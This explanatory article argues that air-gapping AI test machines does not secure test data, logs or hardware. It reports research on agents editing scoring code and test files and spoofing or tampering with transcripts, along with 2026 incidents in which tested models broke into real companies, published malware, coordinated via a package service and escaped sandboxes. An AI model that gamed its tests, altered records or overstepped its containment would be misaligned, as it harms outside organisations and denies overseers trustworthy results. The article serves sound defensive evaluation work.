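# Why an air gap alone does not make AI testing trustworthy: test data, logs and hardware

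## Air gaps, AI tests and what integrity means

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from all outside networks, wired and wireless. Armed forces, stock exchanges and operators of industrial plant use air gaps to protect machines from intruders on the internet. AI testers use them to contain the model being tested. An AI agent, a model that can run commands and use software tools as well as write text, may do damage while its testers are still finding out what it can do, and an air gap limits how far that damage can spread. Interest in air-gapped testing rose in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported security specialists' view that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be sufficient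 for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Isolating a machine does not settle whether people can trust its test results, and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy argued as early as 2016 that an air gap is not enough.

### What counts as an air gap

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an arrangement in which two systems have no physical connection and any data that passes between them does so "only manually, under human control". Shirey's example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk from one to the other.

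The second condition is easy to overlook. Data does cross an air gap, but only when a person carries it. An isolated test machine needs a model, some tasks and the software to run them, so somebody has to carry all of that in and carry the results out.

Shirey's wording leaves some doubt about radio links. Members of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and issuers of web certificates agree on common rules, were still debating the question in 2022. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) is a reply to a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly". TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, a dictionary entry for IT staff, excludes both wired and wireless links.

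Other sources use the term much more broadly. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside physical ones, but notes that they offer less robust security. The *logical perimeter* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary uses "air gap" for the point at which a suitable authority reviews a system's output before it goes any further. So a laboratory that describes its test as air-gapped may mean that the machine had no cable and no radio, or only that it had a firewall.

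The firewall is a form of logical isolation, in which software or configuration enforces the separation while a physical connection remains. It is cheaper than an air gap and much easier to keep up to date, but it works only while the settings are right. OpenAI reported that Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models, ran security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access, and that a misconfiguration let the models reach the public internet. The best argument for an air gap is that a wrong setting cannot open a connection that does not physically exist.

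A sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted code, including the commands that an AI agent issues. Most sandboxes are a small-scale form of logical isolation. Some are containers, which are walled-off groups of processes that share the operating system of the machine they run on, and others are virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer in software. Testers can also put a sandbox on an air-gapped machine to isolate the machine from outside networks as well. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how hard it is for the model to escape from the sandbox into the host machine, and what it can reach over a network. An air gap addresses only the network axis.

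An offline copy of the web differs from an air gap. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that in October 2026 OpenAI moved the training of its most advanced models from the live internet to a stored version of the web. This change applied to training, not testing, and it replaced the pages the models could read without necessarily disconnecting anything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, adds that OpenAI's own agents then tested the new barriers and found holes. OpenAI also uses "offline" for a feature of ChatGPT, which is itself an online service. *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes this feature as searching cached and indexed pages.

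A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Testers can use one to send records out of an isolated machine without letting anything back in. The protection can be very strong, but the transfer is automatic, so a machine with a one-way link has no air gap in Shirey's sense.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model can repair faulty software without supervision. It prepares 100 small programs, each with one known fault, and decides before the test that the model must repair at least 90 of them before it can work on the payroll system. The parts of this example are typical of AI tests.

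The model being tested consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and settings such as its standing instructions. Both have to match the version the company intends to use. If a technician loads last month's weights by mistake, the score will be for last month's model.

The next part is the test harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, runs its actions, records them and scores the result. In Inspect, the open-source framework that UK AISI built, the harness sits outside the sandbox. The model requests a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model requests another. The test procedure has to stay fixed, meaning the wording of the task, the tools available, the time limit and the number of attempts. A model with three attempts at each program has an easier test than a model with one. Running the harness outside the sandbox puts it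 beyond the agent's direct reach, though AISI is already considering the possibility that future agents will try to access Inspect's own code.

"Harness" also has broader meanings. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published in November 2026, counts monitoring, controls and supporting infrastructure as parts of a testing harness. In other advice, ASD uses the word for the scaffolding that turns a model into a working agent, such as planning, tool use and output checks, whether or not anyone is testing the agent.

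Integrity in this setting means that nothing changes without authority. For example, the harness copies the first set of task files, one faulty program, into the sandbox. The agent is supposed to change this copy, but the master copy must stay the same so that the next model takes the same test.

For each program, the testers also hold an answer key, which here is a set of checks that a correct repair will pass. The key must stay unaltered, and the agent must not see it. When the agent says it has finished, the scorer runs the checks on the repaired program and records a pass or a fail. The scorer must follow rules that the testers set in advance, including rules for awkward cases, such as a program that passes every check but now takes an hour to run.

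During the test, the harness logs each request, command and output with its time. The log has to be complete and in the right order because a pass mark alone does not show how the agent earned it. If the checks are weak, an agent that deleted the troublesome feature could get the same mark as one that repaired the fault, and only the log would let a reviewer tell them apart.

Everything so far runs on one or more host machines. Each host has disks, memory, an operating system and firmware, which is low-level software that is stored in a device and runs before or beneath the operating system. If any of these differ from what the testers believe they have, the rest of the inventory is also in doubt, because the harness reads the answer key and writes the log through the operating system.

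At the end of the test, a manager reads "93 out of 100", compares it with the threshold of 90, and approves the model for payroll. The manager probably didn't watch any of the test. The decision depends on a single score that every part of the test apparatus helped produce, and on a threshold that nobody should have changed after seeing the score.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, give a more formal inventory. They use "sandbox" for the whole experiment, where a security engineer would mean only the restricted environment, and they write it as

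S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

In the payroll example, U is the model under test, E is the environment of faulty programs it works in, and B is the boundary around them. C is the set of conditions the testers can vary, such as the type of fault. M is the monitoring, I is whatever lets the testers step in and stop a run, and A is the set of records they keep. R is the remaining risk, for instance from kinds of fault that none of the 100 programs contained. An air gap is a decision about B, so the testers still have to look after M and A by other means.

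### Containment, integrity and validity

Computer security has traditionally aimed at three properties, and the payroll test needs all three. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read something, so the agent never sees the answer key. Integrity means that nobody changes something without authority, so the key the scorer uses on Friday is the one the testers approved on Monday. Availability, in Shirey's definition, means that a system is accessible and usable on demand by those entitled to it. If a disk fills up after program 60 and the harness stops, the company does not have its result, even though no secret has leaked and no file is wrong.

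Those properties apply to any computer system. To judge an AI test, it helps to ask three questions about the result instead.

Containment means keeping the effects of a system under test inside the test environment. This involves more than protecting secrets, because an agent that sends an email or changes a file on someone else's server has had an outside effect even if it revealed nothing. Anything that gets out needs a channel, which is any path by which information can enter or leave the system under test. Network cables are channels, and so is a disk in a technician's pocket.

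A test has integrity if its tasks, answers, scoring and records are what the testers intended and no person or program has altered them without authority. Accidents can also compromise integrity. If the technician carries in an outdated answer key, the score will be wrong even if the machine is perfectly isolated.

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. Suppose that nothing escaped, every file was correct, and the model really did repair 93 small programs. Its score may still be a poor guide to how it would do on a payroll system, which may be a thousand times longer than any of those programs and have faults that appear only when two parts interact. Singh and colleagues give a hypothetical case from robotics in which a control model passes a large set of simulated trials and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulator had idealised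 how the gripper gives under pressure.

Any combination of good and bad answers to these questions is possible, so a good answer to one is little evidence about the others. The questions do overlap in places, however. Singh and colleagues distinguish several kinds of validity, including internal validity, which fails when something other than the model produced the score. For example, a change in how the test platform schedules its work can look like an improvement in the model. Reviewers cannot catch this mistake without the platform's configuration and a trace of the run, so validity here depends on the integrity of the records. Singh and colleagues also propose a strict rule that a claim about how a system will behave in real use can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs, which means that excellent containment cannot make up for a missing log.

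### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools let testers check whether a file has changed. Both work without a network connection, so testers can use them on isolated machines.

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short value of fixed length, the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but moving one comma changes the hash completely. For a file x and a hash function H, the hash is d = H(x). Many files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes. But SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes (about 10⁷⁷), and a good hash function leaves no practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first.

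For the payroll test, a tester computes and records the hash of the approved answer key. After a colleague carries the key across the air gap, the isolated machine computes the hash again. If the two values match, the key arrived unchanged. A hash that travels on the same disk as the key will reveal a copying error but gives little protection against someone who can rewrite the disk, so the testers need to get the original hash by a route they trust.

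A digital signature removes much of that difficulty. The signer has a pair of matching keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. In Shirey's account Alice signs data with her private key, and Bob uses her public key to verify the signature. In practice the signing software usually works on the hash:

s = Sign(private key, H(x)).

Bob's software takes the file, the signature s and the public key, and returns "valid" or "invalid". Bob needs a trustworthy copy of Alice's public key, but he can get it once, long before the test, and use it to check any number of files. A valid signature is evidence that the answer key is unchanged and that whoever holds the private key approved it.

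Neither tool checks whether the contents were correct to begin with. If the testers sign an answer key with the wrong check for program 17, the signature will verify and the score for that program will be wrong. A log altered before signing will also verify, so it matters how soon after each event the log is signed. Since anyone with the private key can produce valid signatures, the testers have to keep that key away from the machine where the agent runs.

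## The argument that an air gap is not enough

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how researchers could safely test an AI system before they understood what it could do or what it was trying to achieve. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with roughly human ability at most intellectual tasks. Nobody had built one in 2016, and the paper was partly a plan for a laboratory that might do so unexpectedly. Babcock and colleagues wrote that disconnecting the computer reduces the number of channels but "does nothing to preserve the integrity of test data or the test hardware".

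Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy expanded the claim a year later in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They accepted that a laboratory can physically disconnect its test machines, but listed three things this does not protect: the tests, the systems that monitor them, and the hardware, to which a system under test might make lasting changes. The point about hardware is more specific than the 2016 wording. A lasting change to firmware during one test, for example, could make later tests unreliable.

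Both papers list physical isolation as one of several mechanisms a laboratory could layer, and neither opposes air gaps. But the 2016 paper warns that air gaps burden developers, who may make their own connections to get round a technical problem.

### Six requirements for a test container

Babcock and colleagues use "container" more broadly than people do when discussing sandboxes. They mean whatever a laboratory adds to the software around a system to make tests safe and their results trustworthy.

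The 2016 paper starts from an ideal in which everything the system does is a series of pure, deterministic function calls. Such a function takes known inputs, returns an output and changes nothing else, and the same inputs always give the same output. If a real system behaved this way, its developers would know everything that went in and came out, and they could repeat any run. Each of the paper's six requirements guards against some departure from this ideal.

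| Requirement | What the container has to do | What an air gap contributes |
|---|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Let developers know everything the system interacts with, including radio interference, leftover data on a disk and anything it stores between tests | Partly meets: it removes outside networks, but leftover data and hand-carried disks remain |
| Intact logs | Keep logs and debugging information out of the system's control, so that they show what it really computed | Leaves untouched |
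| Reliable checks | Run checks that halt the test if something goes wrong, and that the system can neither remove nor examine in detail | Leaves untouched |
| Reproducibility | Give the same result when developers rerun the system on the same inputs | Partly meets: live network content can no longer vary, but other sources of randomness remain |
| Secure reset | Return the hardware to a clean state after each test, and never let the system rewrite firmware | Leaves untouched |
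| Separation between experiments | Stop experiments that run together, or on the same hardware, from passing information to each other | Partly meets: it separates the machine from outside machines, but not two experiments on the same machine |

An air gap therefore meets none of the six in full. Babcock and colleagues didn't grade it row by row, and the three "partly" entries are a little more generous than their text. The entry for reproducibility is the most debatable. An air gap stops a test from reading live web pages, whose changes make the test hard to repeat. But two runs can also differ because parallel processes finish in a different order. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues ask for all randomness to come from a seed, a recorded starting number that lets developers regenerate the same "random" choices, and disconnecting a machine doesn't achieve this.

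The three "untouched" entries are based on the assumption, shared by Babcock and colleagues, that the threat is the system inside the container. Babcock and colleagues reported that no software available in 2016 met all six requirements. They proposed defence in depth, which combines several different safeguards so that the failure of one does not defeat the whole. The measures range from light to heavy in the burden they place on developers.

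### The argument step by step

The argument takes up only a sentence or two in each paper. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can trust a test result only if the tasks, answers, scores and records behind it are what the testers intended, and the machine ran what they believe it ran.
2. The system under test may alter some of these things.
3. An air gap cuts the machine's outside connections but does not limit what the system can change on the machine itself.
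4. An air gap alone therefore does not make a test result trustworthy.

The first premise is close to ordinary practice in safety engineering. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method for building a structured argument that a system is safe. In one of its examples, a test process is sound if the means of judging the outcomes is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. A side condition, which also needs evidence, is that nothing else threatens the test's soundness. Hardware in an unknown state is the kind of threat this condition should cover.

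The premise is too strong, though, if read strictly. In the payroll example, the model repaired 93 programs and needed 90. A damaged task file for one program could change the score by one at most, and the model would pass either way. The manager only needs to know that no alteration was large enough to change the decision. But the testers can't establish that without good records of what happened, so even this weaker premise requires intact logs.

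Direct experimental evidence now supports the third premise. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave AI agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each agent worked in a folder that held the task, its data and the scoring code. The experimenters told the agents to improve the score and did not mention tampering. When the official score came from the code in the folder, agents compromised it in about half of the episodes. When the experimenters used an untouched copy of the code from outside the folder, agents still tried to alter the scoring code, but no attempt succeeded. The conditions differed in which files an agent could read or change and in which copy of the scoring code counted. None added or removed a network connection, so an air gap would not have changed the agents' power over the scoring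 code.

The experiment is less informative about how often agents tamper. Both models were small and are now old, and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The result also pools two agent designs that ran equally often, so a rate of one half could mean that both tampered or that one did it nearly every time.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks designed to cheat. Protecting the scorer stopped the attacks from changing the score but not from reading hidden test data. Blocking access to that data had the opposite result, and only the two protections together stopped both kinds of cheating.

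### Whether "nothing" is too strong

One objection is that an air gap does protect integrity against some people. *The AGI Containment Problem* concentrates on the system under test, but outsiders may also want to change a result. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) covers tests of general-purpose AI models (GPAI) that evaluators run over a network. The threats it lists include outsiders who break in to steal data, manipulate results or disrupt the test. In its most serious scenario, a government-sponsored group gets into the evaluators' systems to steal a model's weights or interfere with the evaluation. In a more ordinary one, an evaluator leaves login details somewhere unsecured. An air gap would block remote access in both cases, since stolen login details are of little use if no network leads to the machine.

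The objection is correct, and "nothing" is too strong as a general statement about integrity. The 2016 paper is also inconsistent on this point, because Babcock and colleagues later write that an air gap "does little" to address the other requirements, which is easier to defend.

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to make the difference precise. They judge a piece of evidence by how well it discriminates between a claim and its denial. One measure they describe, which comes from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

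[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if c is false. Let e be the fact that the machine had no outside connection during the test. If c is the claim that no remote intruder changed the results during the test, P(e | not c) is close to zero because the intruder would have needed a connection, so the measure is close to 1, its maximum. If c is the claim that the model under test did not change the results, the two probabilities are about equal and the measure is about zero, because a model that can write to the answer key can do so with or without a network.

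So an air gap can be excellent evidence about remote intruders but almost none about the model. Even its protection against intruders covers only the period of isolation. Someone who altered the answer key on an office computer before a technician carried it across the gap needs no connection on the day of the test. The argument still holds because its third premise is about the system inside the gap.

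### Whether altered results matter if nothing escapes

Someone could also accept that a contained model might spoil its own test, but argue that a wrong score harms nobody if the model can't reach anything outside the room.

An air gap can contain a false score only while the score stays in the room, and testers carry the results out because the results are the reason for running the test. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expect executives who may have little technical background to decide whether to deploy an AI system or stop using it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An executive who reads one will usually have no independent way to notice that somebody or something altered a score. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that forged records can lead to a dangerous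 decision even if nobody attacks the system in use.

The objection holds for a researcher who wants to watch a system behave and will delete it afterwards whatever the result. This is a rare reason for testing, and it is not the purpose discussed in the containment papers. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues described containment as a tool for testing and developing safer systems, and agreed with critics that it is not a long-term solution. On that view, most systems worth testing will eventually leave the container, and the test results will help people decide when.

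A calculation with invented numbers shows how much altered results can matter. Suppose that 20% of models have some dangerous property, and that a test with unaltered results flags 90% of those models and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 200 have the property, and the test flags 180 of them and passes 20. It flags 40 of the 800 harmless models and passes 760. Of the 780 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a model that passes has a 2.6% chance of having the property, down from 20% before the test.

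Now suppose that something turns half of the true flags into passes. Ninety more dangerous models pass, and the chance rises to 110 in 870, or 12.6%. In general,

P(dangerous | pass) = p(1 − t(1 − a)) / [p(1 − t(1 − a)) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the share of models with the property (0.20), t is the share of those that an honest test flags (0.90), f is the share of harmless models that it flags by mistake (0.05), and a is the share of true flags that become passes.

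| True flags turned into passes (a) | Models that pass, out of 1,000 | Dangerous models among them | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 780 | 20 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 798 | 38 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 870 | 110 | 12.6% |
| All | 960 | 200 | 20.8% |

Changing only 18 of 1,000 results nearly doubles the risk that a model that passes is harmful. If all the true flags disappear, a model that passes is slightly more likely to be harmful than an untested one (20.8% against 20%), because the test then flags only harmless models. The executive, who doesn't know about the alterations, still believes the risk is 2.6%.

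The formula does not include the number of channels, so cutting a machine's outside connections from five to none changes the risk only if it lowers a, the share of altered flags. That happens if intruders were altering flags over one of those connections. If the model was altering them on its own machine, a and the risk stay the same.

### Whether a system would tamper with its own test

The second premise was the weakest part of the argument in 2016, because Babcock and colleagues had no experiments to cite. They reasoned from AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's "basic AI drives" thesis, which holds that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. They inferred that an AGI that knew about the test would probably want to pass, even if it lacked the property being tested, and would probably want to control the test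 environment. By 2017 they were writing that an unsafe AGI would likely be motivated to falsify tests and monitoring.

They knew this was uncertain. The 2017 paper suggests that even if the thesis is false, it can still serve as an upper bound on how hard containment might be. That is reasonable for an engineer deciding how strong to build something, but it gives a sceptic no reason to think tampering is likely.

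The 2016 paper also contains another argument for the premise, which has held up better. It describes a hypothetical system that plays the video game Super Mario Brothers with a high score as its only objective. Human players had already found bugs in such games that let them skip levels or even run their own code. A capable system might use similar bugs to set its score to the largest number the game can store, 2³¹ − 1, and then look for ways to go higher. The system needs only a score to raise and a way to raise it that its developers didn't intend, so the argument doesn't depend on a wish to survive.

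Recent evidence is mostly of this second kind. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists, among other evaluation failures, agents that changed the evaluation code to report success regardless of their real performance. The most detailed experiment is in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), which used 20 small programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification, promised acceptance if all the tests passed, and forbade any change to the test file. The agents' code ran in containers with no network access.

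Qwen3.7-Plus edited the test file anyway in 18 of its 120 episodes, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 9 of 120. The lack of a network did not protect those files. Two Claude models never edited the file or cheated in any other way in 240 episodes, so not every capable model tampers with the file.

Editing the tests was also the less common way to cheat. Among the three models that cheated, only 27 of 264 cheating episodes involved editing a test. In the other 237, the test file was intact but the score was still misleading, so these were failures of validity that protecting the files would not have prevented. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never edited the test file, but in 103 of 120 episodes it wrote a program that broke the specification to pass the faulty test.

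Two further results count against the idea that self-preservation drove the cheating. The three models cheated in 68% of episodes with no added pressure and in 67% when the instructions threatened a shutdown. Criticism for repeated failure raised the rate to 86%. Ozer and Nti caution that this breakdown was exploratory, and that models may have read the shutdown threat as a sign that they were in a test. The experimenters also tried adding a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it, and that the agent should leave such a test failing and report the conflict. In 280 further episodes with seven models, none cheated. Much of the behaviour therefore looks like a poor way of resolving an unclear instruction. Testers can add such a sentence when they foresee a conflict, but, as Ozer and Nti point out, they can't foresee every one.

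The experiment could not show whether agents would alter logs, because the agents had no access to them. However, Ozer and Nti cite figures from an investigation by Wijk and colleagues (2026) into the Hugging Face incident. About 7% of the transcripts contained spoofed tool calls, and at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. The next section describes that incident and others from 2026, and later sections discuss tampering with test data and scores and with logs and monitoring.

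The argument depends only on the claim that a system under test may alter something that matters, and several models have now done that. It does not require the unproven claim that advanced systems generally want to control their tests. It holds even if the system has no motive, because an agent that overwrites a results file by accident leaves the testers with the same wrong score as one that does it on purpose.

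### The weakest-link rule

The argument so far shows that an air gap leaves gaps in the evidence. It doesn't show how much those gaps should reduce confidence in a particular result, and the weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues is one answer to that. They divide the evidence from a test into 15 dimensions. These include containment, reproducibility and observability, which is roughly how well the logs and other records capture what happened. Reviewers grade each dimension as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong for the particular claim that they want to make. The strongest grade that the claim itself can have is then

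L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D).

D is the claim, e(d) is the grade for dimension d, and Rel(D) is the set of dimensions, any one of which would invalidate the argument for the claim if it failed.

Suppose the payroll test is run on an air-gapped machine, and the claim is that the model properly repaired at least 90 of the 100 programs. Containment is Strong, because the testers checked the boundary and documented it. Reproducibility is Moderate. Observability is Weak, because the harness saved the final marks but lost most of the commands, so nobody can tell a real repair from a deleted feature. The lowest grade sets the grade of the claim, so the claim is Weak, and moving the machine to a better-shielded room would not change that. Complete logs would raise the claim to Moderate, where reproducibility would limit it. If observability and reproducibility had both been Weak,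 the testers would have had to improve both to strengthen the claim.

A different claim about the same test, that nothing left the machine while it ran, could be Strong. The air gap directly supports this claim. The company needs good evidence about the boundary, but it may not need to know how the agent repaired each program. It would be a mistake to substitute this claim for the one about repairs.

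Singh and colleagues also give an example with the opposite weakness, using WebArena and ToolSandbox, test environments in which agents use imitation websites and software tools. In the example, the records are complete and the runs are repeatable, so both are graded Strong. But nothing shows that the permission controls would work with people's real accounts. Containment is therefore graded Absent for the claim that the agents are safe to use with real accounts, so the claim itself is also graded Absent.

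The rule has limits, some of which Singh and colleagues state. Deciding what belongs in Rel(D) takes judgement, and a company under pressure might be tempted to leave out an awkward dimension, although Singh and colleagues forbid this. The grades are ranks, not probabilities, and a full set of Strong grades doesn't prove the claim true.

The weakest grade is only an upper limit on overall confidence, which can be much lower because small doubts add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven independent components, all of them necessary. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

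It also depends on reviewers assigning the right grades, and an altered record can mislead them. Reviewers will mark down logs with obvious gaps, but they may grade logs Strong if an agent or an insider has edited them to look complete. According to Singh and colleagues, this produces false assurance only if the alteration raises the lowest grade among the necessary dimensions, because raising any other grade does not change the result. In an isolated test with poor logs, the logs have the lowest grade. A dishonest tester would therefore gain nothing by faking better evidence of containment, but could raise the whole claim from Weak to Moderate with a convincing false log.

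## What cutting connections achieves, and how isolation has failed in practice

Containment is worth having even when it does not make a test's score more credible, because a test can harm people outside it. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems over the internet, which a true air gap would have prevented.

### The case for air-gapping

A model needs a network connection to attack a distant computer, send an email, publish software, fill in a web form or copy its own weights to an outside server. Removing the connection prevents all of these, along with actions that nobody thought to forbid. A filter is weaker in this respect because somebody has to decide in advance what it should block.

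An air gap also doesn't rely on the model behaving well, because the connection is missing in every run. This matters most in tests of hacking ability, which developers often run with some safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do. Safeguards on behaviour can be very effective. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's propensity to attack infrastructure during one such test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the harness and standing instructions of ordinary ChatGPT. But developers run these tests so often that rare failures still happen. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which involved break-ins, or about one in 23,500.

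Several security specialists called for air gaps soon after OpenAI's first disclosure. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach, "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Sidhu argued that agents will look for weaknesses in each layer of containment and use them to reach the next, so air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore". Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said developers should "definitely" consider it as a matter of responsibility to the wider public. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology, a large technology reseller, agreed that the industry needs a safe place for such tests and pointed to his company's test centre.

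These specialists work for firms that sell security products and services, and they spoke four weeks before OpenAI published its full account. But Sidhu's description of how the agents behaved has held up well. The specialists wanted to stop agents from reaching other people's systems, and an air gap is well suited to that. They were not claiming that air-gapped tests are trustworthy.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, was more doubtful. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he accepted that tighter sandboxes help but said they don't solve the underlying problem of building a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. This objection is weaker against an air gap than against a software boundary, which may contain a flaw that only the model finds. It still has some force, because people carry files across the gap and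 act on what the model produces. Chan also worried that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested, which they can do just as well on a disconnected machine.

### An assumed gap: Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests in an environment run by Irregular, whose exercises for OpenAI also turned out to have internet access. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, neither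 of which had noticed the problem.

The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained login credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In a third exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

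In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. That incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three, from April, for about three months. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations attacked in the other incidents, and neither had detected the activity.

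The first review missed the January incident because it left out some transcripts of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Checking the network connection before each test could have revealed the internet access with much less work.

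Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since Claude had been given false information and seemed to think the real internet was part of the exercise. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task, and had been reckless about possible harm.

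The disagreement matters for training, but much less for containment. A closed connection would have stopped the model whether it was confused or reckless, and Anthropic believed that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Other safeguards depended more on how the model understood its situation. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake.

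Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Under these rules, partners should use a sandbox with no internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation. They should also tell the model what it may and may not do, instead of making claims about the environment that could be wrong.

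The new rules allow one outside connection, to the model's application programming interface (API), the service that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. A partner can therefore follow the rules exactly and still not have an air gap. The test needs this connection because the sandbox and the model run in different places. Removing the connection would require Anthropic to give the partner a copy of the weights, or the partner to bring the test to Anthropic.

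### A permitted exception: OpenAI and Hugging Face

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it described the test environment as "highly isolated". The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a service on OpenAI's internal network. That service fetched packages from public repositories and kept copies, so the sandboxes were indirectly connected to the internet.

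The trouble started well before July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it could not reach, and left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that should have been working separately were communicating through the service. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

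An internal team saw signs of both problems in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the message board meant. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents' activity then grew so heavy that the package service went down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

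The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Some guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and set out to get them. OpenAI reported that between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also found that they used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it. Agents separately gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though the company found no effect on customer data.

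Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, according to OpenAI. Other agents carried on, so these refusals did not protect Hugging Face.

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. The network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through the package service, which was an exception to the isolation.

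OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, 55 days after the first unintended internet access and nine days after the intrusion began. Hugging Face had already detected and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's staff had seen part of the activity within days of the first access in May, but did not put the warning signs together.

OpenAI responded by stopping ExploitGym, blocking outbound access and eventually removing the package service from the affected research environment. It wrote that its ban on direct internet access "proved insufficient" when sandboxes could use shared services and other indirect routes. Its new rules for high-risk work also forbid indirect access, except through a cached web service when a task needs one.

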